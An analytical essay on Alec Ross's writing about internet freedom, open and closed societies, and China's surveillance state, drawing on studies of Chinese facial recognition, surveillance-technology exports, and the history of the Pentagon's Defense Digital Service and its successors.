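# Alec Ross on US–China technology competition, AI and digital authoritarianism

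## From internet freedom to open and closed societies, 2009–2016

Alec Ross (born 1971) is an American writer on technology policy. From April 2009 to 2013 he was senior adviser for innovation to Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, who created the post for him. Before that, he convened the technology and media policy committee for Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign, and earlier he co-founded One Economy, a nonprofit that brought technology to low-income people. He has written two books, *The Industries of the Future* (2016) and *The Raging 2020s* (2021). In 2018 he ran for governor of Maryland but lost in the Democratic primary. According to his website, he now teaches at the University of Bologna's business school as a distinguished visiting professor and is also a board partner at the venture capital firm Amplo.

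Much of what Ross has said about China concerns digital authoritarianism, a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor and control its population. Examples include filters that block foreign news sites and networks of street cameras with facial recognition. At the State Department, Ross worked on the American response, a policy called internet freedom that promoted uncensored access to the internet abroad.

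### What the policy assumed

According to NDN (2010), a Democratic-leaning think tank in Washington, Ross and NDN's founder, Simon Rosenberg, had already written in 2007 that one could no longer imagine free societies without the freedoms of commerce, expression and community that the global network can bring. Clinton made internet freedom a prominent part of US foreign policy with a speech in January 2010, days after Google announced that it would stop censoring its search results in China. Congress provided $76 million for this work from 2008 to 2011, according to Brookings' *Internet Freedom*. The State Department spent the money on getting activists past government firewalls, training them in digital safety and keeping their websites up under attack. Brookings considered the sum modest compared with what authoritarian states spend on filtering and monitoring, and warned that circumvention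 software can fail and expose its users.

Ross described the department's approach in "Internet Freedom: Historic Roots and the Road Forward", a 2010 article for the *SAIS Review of International Affairs*. *In the SAIS Review* (duPont, 2010) lists it next to an article by Min Jiang on China's rival doctrine of "internet sovereignty", which holds that each state governs the internet inside its own borders. Ross had lectured on internet freedom at Princeton that April, and *Alec Ross on Internet Freedom at Princeton CITP* (Zuckerman, 2010) contains notes from the lecture.

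The lecture began with Alexandria in the third century BC, a city that tolerated dissent and religious difference and gave scholars like Euclid a place to work. Five centuries later, the emperor Caracalla was mocked there, killed 20,000 young men and closed the society down. Ross traced the same contest through medieval Baghdad and the printing press to the present. He concluded that the twentieth century's contest between left and right would give way to one between open and closed in the twenty-first. He noted that young people demand digital media and predicted that market forces would eventually make oppressive governments yield, with a more open internet and more open societies in five to fifteen years, between 2015 and 2025.

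Ross's internet freedom work focused less on China than one might expect. Google's quarrel with Beijing was in the news, and Ross asked his audience to drop the story of "one country, one company, one strategy", meaning China, Google and circumvention software. China was already turning its internet into an "intranet", a national network behind a wall. He thought the countries worth the effort were those just coming online in large numbers, which might or might not copy China. He still held this view as he left government in March 2013, when he told reporters in Geneva that Thailand and Ukraine would help to settle the internet's future by choosing whether to follow China, according to The Moscow Times' *Official Sees Increasing Investment in Internet Monitoring* (2013). He had not settled on an enemy either. Polis (LSE)'s *Who Are We Fighting The Information War With?* (2011) reported that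 someone at the London School of Economics asked him whom the United States was fighting in the "information war" he had mentioned, and that the question made him stop.

Ross explained how connection changes politics in an essay for CNN in June 2012. He emailed it to Clinton, who called it "a very good analysis", and the State Department later released the exchange (Clinton and Ross, 2015, *Short essay for CNN*). He argued that connection technologies, meaning the internet and mobile phones, let a movement grow in days, where it once took years of building personal ties. He wrote that they also carry information past the governments and broadcasters that used to control it, and produce leaderless movements that form and fall apart quickly.

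Ross used Tunisia as his detailed example. In 2008, large protests broke out in the Gafsa mining basin but never spread beyond it. In December 2010, a fruit vendor named Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire in the small town of Sidi Bouzid, and the protests that followed brought down the president, though they started out far smaller than Gafsa's. Ross attributed the difference to how footage spread. People in Sidi Bouzid filmed the protests on their phones and posted the videos, Tunisians abroad selected and shared them, and Al-Jazeera and other satellite channels showed them to hundreds of millions. The comparison is a good one because the government was the same both times, but protests two years apart differ in more than phones. The footage also reached most people through television, including Al-Jazeera, which is funded by Qatar, an absolute monarchy.

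The downside Ross listed in the essay was that criminals and terrorists get the same tools as everyone else. He did not list state surveillance among the dangers, although he had said at Princeton that the Iranian government quickly learned to turn the internet against the protesters of 2009. In June 2012 he called it pointless to try to regain control of the internet through legislation or surveillance, as Raw Story's *Online innovation threatened by governments, Clinton adviser warns* (2012) reported, and described countries that spent massive sums on surveillance and still could not control their information environment. By the end of August he sounded more worried. He told C-SPAN that a government "with malignant intent" can bend networks to infiltrate, monitor and manipulate, and said the prospect of near-constant surveillance "really scares me". Gallagher (2012) published the transcript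 in *Encroaching Constant Surveillance 'Scares' Senior Clinton Adviser*.

The two views are compatible, since a government may fail to stop a video and still identify everyone who forwarded it. But holding both limits how far a theory built on Tunisia applies. Tunisia's rulers lost because they could not stop the videos. Police who can find the people sharing videos have much less need to block the videos themselves, and the theory explains little about that kind of policing.

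### Who sold the equipment in 2011

Ross's best-known comment on surveillance came in November 2011, after the *Guardian* printed extracts from Gallagher's interview with Jerry Lucas, the American organiser of ISS World, a series of trade shows where governments shop for interception equipment. *Containing Weapons of Mass Surveillance*, by Rebecca MacKinnon for Consent of the Networked, reproduces the passage. Lucas said that manufacturers such as Gamma International, SS8 and Hacking Team should be free to sell to whomever they liked. Asked about Zimbabwe and North Korea, he replied that it was not his job to sort good countries from bad. Ross answered him on Twitter: "With all due respect, Mr. Lucas, people are tortured". He added that sales of these products could have life-and-death consequences.

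Ross addressed the organiser of a trade show, and the vendors in question were the three firms in the article, one British-German, one Californian and one Italian. According to PrivacySOS, an American civil liberties site, the victims he had in mind were activists in the Middle East. The site praised him, then asked whether he would be as hard on warrantless spying in the United States.

The other cases that came to light in those months look similar. *Syria Crackdown Gets Italy Firm's Aid With U.S.-Europe Spy Gear* (2011) described how the Italian company Area was installing a monitoring centre for Syria's state telecoms company, with parts from American and European suppliers. Thirteen filtering devices from the Californian company Blue Coat also turned up in Syria despite a US embargo. Blue Coat said a reseller in Dubai had given Iraq as the destination. Iranian interrogators held phone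 transcripts in front of a beaten journalist, and Roggensack and Walters (2011), in *Excuses, Excuses*, traced the transcripts to technology from Swedish, British and Irish firms. China was also a customer in this trade. According to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, the American network equipment maker Cisco supplied a large video surveillance project in the city of Chongqing in 2011.

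Ross's remarks fit that picture. On C-SPAN he said that Washington could restrict American exports and that Europe had joined in, but that "there are a lot of vendors out there now" and an oppressive government could buy from another country, which he did not name. In March 2013 he described China and Russia as buyers of ever more powerful surveillance technology. The trade show's organisers were already pointing to China as a seller. They argued that American exporters should be left alone because Chinese companies offering the same features replaced those that pulled out. PogoWasRight's *All she wants for Christmas is for us and Congress to ignore* quotes their argument with disgust. In these years Ross treated surveillance export as a Western business with customers in the Middle East, and he took up China's part in spreading surveillance abroad only later.

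### The axis

*The Industries of the Future*, which Ross published three years after leaving the State Department, is mostly about robotics, genomics, digital money, cybersecurity and data. In the last chapters, he asks which countries will get these industries and turns the contest between open and closed societies into a scale for ranking countries. Ross (2016) wrote that the dominant divide of the new century is between countries with open political and economic models and countries with closed ones.

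Ross uses several criteria to judge how open or closed a society is. In a 2010 talk at Harvard, summarised in *Alec Ross traces technology's impact on open/closed societies* (Sims, 2010), he described open societies as those that encourage dissent and the free flow of information. In closed societies, he said, only the elite prospers, the authorities enforce religious and cultural norms, and there is no democracy. His book adds the position of women, which he treats as the best single indicator of an innovative culture.

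The book's introduction states flatly that "Innovation doesn't happen in closed environments", and Ross had two reasons for expecting open countries to win. He thought research needs people who are free to contradict each other, a lesson he drew from Alexandria. He also expected innovative companies, which can choose their locations, to avoid countries that hold women back.

Estonia is the model case of an open society. In the review *A jövő iparágai*, Kovács (2017), a specialist at Hungary's central bank, retells how the government that followed Soviet rule made the country friendly to new companies through economic reforms in the early 1990s, and how every school had an internet connection by 1998. By the time Ross visited, the whole economy seemed to him an "e-economy". The example shows that a small, poor country can open up and do well, but it can't show much more, because Estonia has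 1.3 million people, rich Nordic neighbours and, since 2004, membership of the European Union.

The book's introduction compares India and China from 1982 to 2012, which is a harder case for the axis, though Ross does not use it as a test. Poverty fell from 60 to 22 percent in India and from 84 to 13 percent in China. India was a democracy with a free press throughout and China was neither democratic nor free, yet China went from having the higher poverty rate to having the lower one. Ross attributes both declines to the countries opening their economies and joining the world market. That is a reasonable account of poverty, but it relies only on the economic part of openness. If it is right, free speech and elections did not cause the declines, or at least China managed without them.

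### Slaughter's grand strategy

In 2016 Anne-Marie Slaughter, who had run the State Department's policy planning staff under Clinton, based a foreign policy on Ross's axis. Her essay, which is on the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's site, credits Ross with lining up countries on an "open-closed axis" and quotes his prediction that societies which embrace openness will "compete and succeed most effectively". She went further than Ross, arguing that the essential divide of the digital age was now between open and closed societies rather than between democracies and autocracies.

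She wanted the next president to build an open international order on three pillars. Open societies would accept some insecurity as the price of liberty and would limit concentrated public and private power, including by giving people a share in the value of their data. Open governments would publish what they do and let citizens take part in it. Her example was the Open Government Partnership, which eight countries founded in 2011 and which had 70 members by 2016. The international system would open its postwar institutions to rising states, cities, charities and companies. Her main opponent, Joshua Ramo, looked at the same networks but concluded that the United States should build closed ones and decide who gets in.

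The argument rests on a belief that networks are open by nature, and one of her examples shows how much that belief can overlook. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, President Erdoğan and his supporters used FaceTime and Twitter to get around the soldiers who held the television stations. This defeated an attempt to control information, but it also saved a president who went on to shut more than a hundred news outlets and jail tens of thousands of people.

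### China on the scale

China innovates despite restricting politics and information, and Ross's own book contained evidence of this. According to Kovács's account of the book, China was spending heavily on robotics under the state programme Made in China 2025 and catching up fast in genomics, where the Beijing Genomics Institute had more of the key machines than the United States. China was also open by the measure Ross trusted most, women's equality. He held the country up as an example of how that equality helps an economy, citing the 51 percent of senior management posts that women filled there in 2013.

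Ross answers with a middle category. He wrote that new competition and "political necessity" have produced a series of hybrid models, and he called the Chinese system a form of "hybrid capitalism". That describes China well enough, but it weakens his prediction. If a hybrid can succeed by opening its economy while keeping its politics closed, the axis no longer gives anyone a reason to expect that China will lose its new industries because of its closed politics. To defend the prediction, Ross would have to show that hybrids stall at some point or have to open further to keep going. His first example makes this harder, because Alexandria in its great period was ruled by the Ptolemies, absolute kings who let scholars argue but gave nobody a vote.

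Kovács made a different criticism, that the book counts on governments to find the right direction and neglects economic freedom. This criticism has some merit. The American investor Reid Hoffman (Hoffman, in *America*) quotes Ross as saying that prosperity goes to societies that can adapt and "direct their citizens toward industries that are growing", a statement that a planning ministry in Beijing could endorse.

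The firm distinction Ross drew between China and the United States in 2016 was a legal one. The FBI wanted Apple to weaken the iPhone's software so that agents could read a dead terrorist's phone. Ross sided with Apple. He told an audience at the Carnegie Council (2016) that China would demand the same access and use it for "political dissent investigations", since not every country has a rule of law that respects rights. American surveillance worried him much less. He said officials were looking for terrorists and the law kept them from prying into private lives. That was a generous reading less than three years after Edward Snowden had revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Ross was more worried about "sousveillance", ordinary people recording one another with camera phones, and about the trail of data everyone leaves behind. He doubted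 that regulation could do much about either and expected people to get used to them.

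## China's exchange of stability for surveillance, and its spread abroad, 2021

In *The Raging 2020s*, Ross asks what governments, companies and citizens owe one another, a balance of rights and duties he calls the social contract. He says an old contract held for about 150 years: companies shaped people's daily lives, the state could make companies comply, and the people chose their leaders. He thinks it has broken down in the West, and he presents China as offering a different one.

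According to Watson's review of *The Raging 2020s* (2021), Ross sees closed societies as making an exchange in which the state guarantees social and financial stability and citizens give up political power and much of their liberty. A surveillance state makes sure that they comply. In a passage from the book quoted by Kirkus Reviews, Ross writes that China wants surveillance "so total that it becomes impossible for citizens to organize meaningful opposition".

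This is a strange contract because, unlike voters in a democracy, Chinese citizens cannot simply replace a government that stops delivering stability. They would first have to organise, which the surveillance exists to prevent. The arrangement can therefore continue even if the state fails to keep its side, and it is hard to tell how many people would accept it if they could refuse.

Ross treats China's model as a rival anyway, because it promises stability that many Western democracies had stopped providing. According to Kirkus Reviews, he argues that the American government has ceded authority to corporations and that no effective labour movement opposes them. He calculates that if inequality had stayed level for forty years, workers below the top tenth of earners would each have $1,100 more a month. The Nordic welfare states, his other alternative to what he calls Mad Max capitalism, give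 people security from cradle to grave without taking away their votes.

By 2021 Ross was less sure than in 2010 that oppressive governments would yield. Watson takes the book's ultimate question to be whether democracies will renew their contracts or more dictatorial regimes will prevail, which is the old contest between open and closed societies.

Other writers also describe a Chinese bargain. The Harvard sociologist Ya-Wen Lei, whom The Wire China (2023) interviewed about the book *Gilded Cage*, describes a contract of stability and growth in exchange for certain freedoms, which the Communist Party has extended with high-tech tools. In *Surveillance State*, by the journalists Josh Chin and Liza Lin, citizens hand over their data and get more precise governance in return, according to Democracy Digest's summary. Chin and Lin thus treat surveillance as part of what the state offers, whereas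 Ross treats it as the way the state enforces the deal.

Neither Kirkus Reviews nor Watson mentions AI, infrastructure loans or sales of surveillance equipment abroad when describing Ross's account of China. His clearest remarks on surveillance exports are still those from 2011 to 2013, which were mostly about Western vendors. The claim that China spreads its system by selling it therefore comes mainly from other people, though Ross does make the claim about control within China.

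### Cameras and protest at home

The most detailed evidence on control comes from *AI-tocracy*, in which four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) asked whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it then works. They took 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

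Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (roughly a large city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, these purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. They had hardly risen before the unrest. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras, and a year after buying the software they hired fewer officers, with a larger share of the new recruits in desk jobs. CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China* adds that local governments, rather than Beijing, make most of these purchases. Local officials have a reason to buy the technology, since their promotion depends partly on keeping their area quiet.

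Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, which makes it harder to establish whether it works. A simple comparison between places could make the cameras appear to cause protests. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used weather to predict local unrest. Some weather makes protest more likely, for example when it coincides with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. They then checked whether these conditions predicted unrest equally well in places with a lot of facial recognition and places with little.

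A one standard deviation rise in protest-friendly conditions raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations where police had an average stock of facial recognition. The effect was about a quarter smaller where that stock was one standard deviation higher, and about half as large where police had built up both facial recognition and cameras. Cameras alone did not weaken this effect, and neither did AI that banks, hospitals and schools had bought, which makes it less likely that the result just reflects well-run or wealthy cities.

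This is good evidence that facial recognition dampens protest, though it isn't conclusive. The purchases were not random, even though the weather is close to it, and in the simplest version the estimate is statistically significant only by a loose standard. Reducing the effect of bad weather by a quarter also falls far short of making opposition impossible, and Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

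The second half of the study bears on Ross's older claim that innovation doesn't happen in closed environments. Beraja and colleagues looked at companies that won their first security contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, these companies had released about 10 more software products, a 49 percent increase, including some for shops and other commercial customers. They were also three times as likely to start exporting. Companies without contracts were not worse off.

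The likely reason is that a company working for the police can train its software on street video that no private customer could supply, and can reuse what it learns. If so, repression helped produce some of the innovation, which is a bigger problem for Ross's theory than innovation that merely survives repression. However, the products were mostly improvements rather than breakthroughs, and the finding covers a single industry in which governments own the key data. Beraja told MIT's news office that the study does not contradict research showing that democracies grow faster over time (Dizikes 2023, *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*).

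Protest has continued, though. Since June 2022, the American pro-democracy group Freedom House has collected reports of protest from news, civil society groups and Chinese social media for its *China Dissent Monitor*. It logged 3,704 events in 2024 and 5,343 in 2025, a rise of 44 percent. By the autumn of 2025, it had counted six quarters in a row with more protest than a year earlier.

Freedom House's count then fell to 846 events from April to June 2026, 45 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025. *中國「異見」遍地開花！* (吳, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, reports that Freedom House logged 948 in the following quarter, still a third fewer than a year earlier. Freedom House attributes much of the drop to censorship. In February 2026 China's internet regulator ordered platforms to remove content that "incites negative feelings", and from March to June protest posts on Douyin, the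 Chinese TikTok, were down by an estimated half. Fewer posts could also mean fewer protests, so the 2026 figures do not clearly show whether protest declined. The rise in 2025 is better supported, because it appeared even though censors had deleted two-thirds of the protest posts Freedom House checked from the second half of that year.

Facial recognition can suppress protest even while the total number of protests rises. The economists estimated how much unrest it prevents compared with what would otherwise have happened, and a worsening economy can still push the total up. The two sets of figures also barely overlap. The economists' data end in 2020 and come from a news database that recorded about 1,300 events a year, while the monitor, which draws on social media, counted four times as many in 2025. Most small protests probably never reached the database, so nobody knows whether facial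 recognition affects them in the same way.

The protesters' demands are more of a problem for the exchange Ross describes. In the third quarter of 2026, workers led 44 percent of protests and homeowners 27 percent. Construction workers wanted unpaid wages, and homeowners were fighting management companies over fees and shared repair funds. Protests against land seizures and forced moves rose about fivefold from 2023 to 2025. Few of these protesters are demanding political power. They want the economic security that the state was supposed to provide in return for surveillance, and their complaints suggest that it provides this less reliably than it monitors them.

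Local grievances sometimes grow into larger protests. In Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan, a video of teenagers bullying a girl brought hundreds of people to the government building in August 2025. Police cracked down, thousands came out that evening, and some chanted "give us back democracy". In Chongqing the following June, police detained people protesting against a man accused of killing cats and dogs, and the arrests drew bigger crowds over the next few days. Facial recognition helps police track known suspects and frighten people who have time to think about the risk, but it seems less useful against strangers who gather within hours over a video.

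Both crowds were gone within days, and neither left behind an organisation that could challenge the party. Civicus Monitor's *China*, an October 2026 assessment by an international civil society alliance, similarly reports that protests occur but the authorities quickly repress them, and that the authorities have shut down critical civil society groups. Local officials obstruct even the committees that homeowners may legally form. Ross wrote about organised opposition, and the record mostly supports him on that point. But closing groups and arresting activists are old methods, and there is no good way to tell how much the cameras contribute to the lack of organised opposition.

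*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, argues that better software won't remove the remaining uncertainty, because it learns from the behaviour of a frightened public that hides what it thinks.

Mistakes then have a political price, because police who act on a false match can turn a loyal citizen into an angry one.

### Selling the equipment abroad

The companies that equip Chinese police also sell to other governments. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), searched company websites, press releases and news reports and found 1,636 international deals in facial recognition and related systems between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. China also sold to more of the hundred largest economies, 83 compared with 57 for the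 United States.

That is close to the better-known figure in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020), where the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens counted at least 80 countries that had adopted Chinese surveillance and police technology. Both figures count buyers, so a country with one traffic-camera contract counts the same as one whose secret police watch the whole capital.

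China's surveillance AI deals were split almost evenly between mature democracies and a second group, in which Beraja and colleagues combine autocracies and weak democracies. But China sells its other advanced technology, such as robots, to both groups about equally often once the buyers' size and distance are taken into account, while it was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy. American exports did not show this pattern. Voluntary restrictions by American companies don't seem to explain the difference, since the pattern in China's exports predates 2018, when Microsoft became the first of three American firms in the data to restrict its sales.

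In years when unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher, the country was roughly 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China. Mature democracies did not react this way, and unrest did not lead to more purchases from the United States. The estimates are barely statistically significant, but they resemble what the economists found inside China, where police departments also bought surveillance AI after protests.

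Chinese aid and investment explain less of this spread than one might expect. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy the surveillance technology, and Chinese infrastructure investment did not rise in years of unrest. Individual deals can still depend on a loan, as one did in Ecuador.

Ecuador's network, ECU-911, has more than 4,000 cameras. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and the state-owned CEIEC, built most of it, starting in 2011 under President Rafael Correa. Paul Mozur, Jonah Kessel and Melissa Chan described the system for the New York Times in *Made in China, Exported to the World* (2019). Ecuadorian officials had toured Beijing's surveillance system around the time of the 2008 Olympics and wanted something similar. Chinese loans paid for it, and Ecuador committed oil in return. The government presented the cameras as a way to fight crime, and the police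 used them for that, although they had too few officers to watch all the screens.

The footage also went to the domestic intelligence agency, which under Correa had followed and intimidated political opponents. One critic, a retired colonel named Mario Pazmiño, found a camera facing his home. The case shows how easily a government that buys a crime-fighting system can also use it against opponents, if it chooses to. But Ecuador bought China's method of enforcement without becoming a one-party state. Correa left office in 2017, his successor turned against him and closed the intelligence agency, and in 2021 voters chose a conservative banker over Correa's candidate.

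Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist who studies Chinese foreign policy, argued in *A World Safe for Autocracy?* (2019) that China's leaders want a world in which their own rule is safe, and that they will work with democracies and autocracies alike to get it. In her view, their behaviour may help other autocrats, but they aren't trying to produce such states. A Project Syndicate commentary similarly contrasts Xi Jinping, who concentrates on the party's position at home, with Stalin and Khrushchev, who openly promoted revolution abroad. The party has long feared for its survival. *The Mandarin in the Machine* (2022), a review of Chin and Lin's book, recounts that Beijing tightened security around the leaders' compound when Romania's communist dictatorship fell in 1989.

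The trade figures fit Weiss's view reasonably well. Half the deals went to mature democracies, which would be unlikely in a campaign to spread autocracy, and purchases that follow unrest look like decisions by worried buyers. The figures can't rule out a push from Beijing, since Beraja and colleagues had no data on hidden subsidies. Greitens also stresses demand, including from governments that want help with crime.

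Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. One of the 21 heavier buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 lighter buyers. These numbers are small, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the equipment caused the decline. They think that governments tightening their control tend to do several things at once, such as buying cameras, importing weapons and harassing the opposition. Election quality fell by a similar amount in autocracies and weak democracies that bought American systems during unrest, though that estimate is less certain.

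That last result supports Ross's 2012 warning that an oppressive government refused by one vendor could go to another. If demand drives the trade, restrictions on Chinese companies would partly move the business elsewhere. The restrictions might still do some good, because governments seeking surveillance AI in years of unrest turned to China far more than to the United States, and a replacement may cost more or do less.

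## What Ross asked of democratic governments in 2021

In 2021, Ross called on democracies to give their own citizens a better deal, which is the subject of his book *The Raging 2020s*. In two magazine articles that autumn, he also urged them to hire people who can write software.

### A better deal at home

The book's reforms involve all three parties to Ross's social contract. Governments would build stronger safety nets for citizens, and companies would pay fairer wages and taxes. Ross also wants to end shareholder primacy, the doctrine that managers should put owners' profit ahead of workers, customers and neighbours.

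In The Realignment's *Alec Ross*, a podcast episode about the book, Ross discussed the industrial revolution as a precedent, and what lessons its turmoil holds for the 2020s, when the social contract is breaking down again. In Work and Life Podcast's *Alec Ross*, he says the decade began "with citizens and systems raging" and that recovery will take "acts of creation greater than the acts of destruction".

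China matters to Ross's argument because it offers its citizens stability in exchange for surveillance. If closed societies attract people by promising security, a democracy that makes its citizens secure removes that attraction. Ross has evidence that many American workers lost ground, but he also needs to show that such people come to prefer closed government. The book's reviewers mention no surveys or elections that would support this, and in their accounts he only asserts it.

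Safety nets can steady authoritarian governments as well as democratic ones. Germany under Otto von Bismarck, where the emperor chose the government, introduced sickness insurance in 1883 and old-age pensions in 1889, partly to win workers away from the socialists. Beijing could build a better safety net too. Ross's reforms may be good policy, but the best argument for them is what they would do for workers, and that argument would be just as strong if China were not a rival.

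### Code and the people who write it

Ross's request for engineers relates more directly to the rivalry. "The Pentagon's Army of Nerds" appeared in The Atlantic in September 2021, and "From Cold War to 'Code War'" followed in Fast Company in October, with a subtitle about why government needs tech talent now. He had already told HuffPost, "We have graduated from a Cold War to the Code War", adding that he had spent a lot of time in the White House Situation Room and had seen what the government had averted. He considered the weaponization of code, meaning the use of software to spy, steal or do damage, the biggest development in the field.

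If that is right, hiring becomes a security question. A government can stockpile missiles, but someone has to keep updating software as opponents update theirs, and most Americans who do this well are employed by private companies.

Chris Lynch, who ran the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon unit that brought in technologists from industry for short tours, made the argument about China in a 2019 interview with VentureBeat. Thousands of Google employees had protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a military AI project. Lynch said that engineers' refusal to take part would not determine whether governments use AI in war, but would deny the United States their help and perhaps leave it with far worse tools. According to an article in War on the Rocks, China's military doctrine counts experts at big technology companies and universities as assets for the armed forces, while the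 Pentagon competes with American companies for the same few people and often loses.

This complicates Ross's open–closed axis, because the Google protesters were using the same freedom to disagree that he credits for innovation in open societies. An open society may therefore have the best engineers and still be unable to get them to work on its defence. Lynch tried to persuade recruits by promising them a say in decisions alongside generals, and warned that if they stayed away, people who knew nothing about the technology would make those decisions.

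### Tours of duty

Lynch was an entrepreneur from Seattle who had worked at Microsoft, spent seven years at the business software company Daptiv and founded several start-ups, according to FedScoop. He came to Washington to join the US Digital Service, a White House team of technologists, and worked on digitising veterans' health records. In November 2015, Defense Secretary Ash Carter put him in charge of a similar team at the Pentagon.

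Lynch called the job a "tour of duty for nerds". He told Garamone, in *Defense Digital Service Emphasizes Results for Service Members*, that the idea was to bring in very skilled people for one or two years to work on important problems as fast as they could. Some took leave from their companies, and Carter said people could join for a single project, as Breaking Defense reported. By 2019 the unit had seven groups of five to seven people. The team of about forty reported to the defense secretary, which gave it unusual access in one of the world's largest organisations.

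Its best-known project was Hack the Pentagon, the federal government's first bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for the security flaws they find. For about four weeks in the spring of 2016, the Pentagon let vetted hackers attack five of its public websites. More than 1,400 signed up, and they found 138 valid flaws. The exercise cost about $150,000, and Carter said a conventional security audit would have cost more than $1 million. It was a success, and the Pentagon repeated it on other systems. But finding flaws in public websites, the easy part of military computing, takes much less cooperation from the rest of the department than replacing a weapon's software.

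The unit's wider record is harder to judge. In 2018 it built a portable device that uses radio waves to stop drones from dropping grenades on soldiers, but Lynch gave no figures for how well it worked. The Pentagon's inspector general later reviewed ten of the unit's projects and found that five had met their purpose. Staff had kept too few records on the other five for the auditors to tell whether they had.

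The auditors also found that the unit had been fast partly because it exempted itself from the rules. According to the *Audit of the Defense Digital Service Support of DoD* (2024), its directors improperly granted waivers that let staff handle sensitive but unclassified information on unauthorised cloud platforms and collaboration software, which put the information at additional risk. *Defense Digital Service directors used unauthorized tech tools, watchdog finds* (2024), published by Defense One, dates the practice to 2015, when the unit began. The auditors blamed weak supervision by the defense secretary's office. The practice also suggests that staff from the software industry could not or would not work with the tools the Pentagon allowed everyone else.

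### What became of the unit

Three months after Ross's Atlantic article, the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, put the Defense Digital Service, the Pentagon's AI centre and its data office under a new chief digital and AI officer (Federal News Network, 2021). The Defense Digital Service thus lost the independence that Lynch had advertised to recruits. It also struggled to fill its posts, and by 2025 it had 14 people.

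Nearly all of the Defense Digital Service's staff resigned that April. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was cutting federal staff and planned to automate the Pentagon with AI. Jennifer Hay, the director, said her team had expected to be included in those plans. The Daily Beast's *Elite Pentagon Unit Resigns En Masse After Clashing With DOGE* repeats Politico's report that DOGE sidelined them instead, and that every employee Politico interviewed would have stayed otherwise. Hay and 11 others took the government's offer of deferred resignation. "Either we die quickly or we die slowly", she said. SOFX's *Pentagon Defense Digital Service to Shut Down as Entire Staff Resigns* (2025) adds that a hiring freeze, travel limits and the end of remote work had left the team unable to do its job. One departing employee expected its work against enemy drones to stop, while Hay said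 other offices had taken over most active projects.

Similar losses occurred elsewhere. Michigan Public (2025) reported that 21 people from the former US Digital Service, which Musk had taken over as the base for DOGE, resigned together in February 2025. They said they would not use their skills to put Americans' data at risk.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which took over the unit's functions, later stopped reporting to the deputy defense secretary. On 14 August 2025 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, moved it under Emil Michael, the department's research and engineering chief. The office had held powers over policy, research and procurement that the Pentagon normally divides among three under secretaries. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Michael had 60 days to write a department-wide AI strategy and three months to recommend changes to the charter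 that gave the office those powers.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), Feinberg's stated aim was to speed up AI adoption. Some analysts feared that the move would bury the office's work. Many senior and technical staff left during 2025, and the office closed its chief technology officer's directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. An official told DefenseScoop that the closure had "minimal mission impact" because other directorates had their own technical staff. The head of the office left in December for a missile defence programme. In May 2026 Andrew Mapes, one of the remaining leaders, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the new arrangement let the office move much more quickly. He was defending an arrangement he worked in, and he gave no measure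 of the change.

The Pentagon soon began recruiting engineers again. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) reports that the government's personnel agency had announced Tech Force in December 2025, a plan to hire 1,000 people for two-year terms. More than 300,000 employees left the federal government that year. In June 2026 the agency added War Force, which seeks hundreds more people for the Pentagon alone. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to hire ‘hundreds’ of software engineers for 2-year tours* reports that CDAO is using the programme extensively. The job advertisement offered between $125,776 and $197,200 a year and terms of up to four years, according to MeriTalk. The government is thus still using Ross's idea of short tours, on a much larger scale, after the end of the unit that made it famous.

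### Hiring or buying

Many people who know the Pentagon doubt that hiring is its main problem. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said the department has "an innovation adoption problem" because America already makes the best software but gets it to the armed forces too slowly. Lynch himself quoted this approvingly in War on the Rocks in March 2021. By then he was running Rebellion Defense, a Schmidt-backed company that sells software to the military, so both men stood to gain if the Pentagon bought more.

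Writers with less to gain make similar points. In *The Department of Defense Is Getting Its Innovation Act Together*, Blank writes that the department has world-class people and organisations "for a world that no longer exists", because technology changes faster than its acquisition system can respond. In *A Requiem for Defense Innovation*, Kirchhoff compares the Pentagon's innovation units with a small team at Apple that set out in 1989 to invent something like the smartphone and struggled for resources in a company with other priorities. Kirchhoff argues that flat budgets and a lack of support from senior leaders hold such units back.

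The reply is that a government without engineers also buys technology badly. Officials who can't judge software have trouble describing what they need, comparing bids or noticing when a contractor's product doesn't work. The Belfer Center's *The Government Technology Silver Bullet* (2021) points to the unemployment websites and vaccine booking systems that failed during the pandemic and argues that hiring experienced technologists should be the top priority for preventing such failures. The Defense Digital Service made the same case in a recruiting post, *The rebels won*: "Buying technology doesn't make a technology company, having technologists does."

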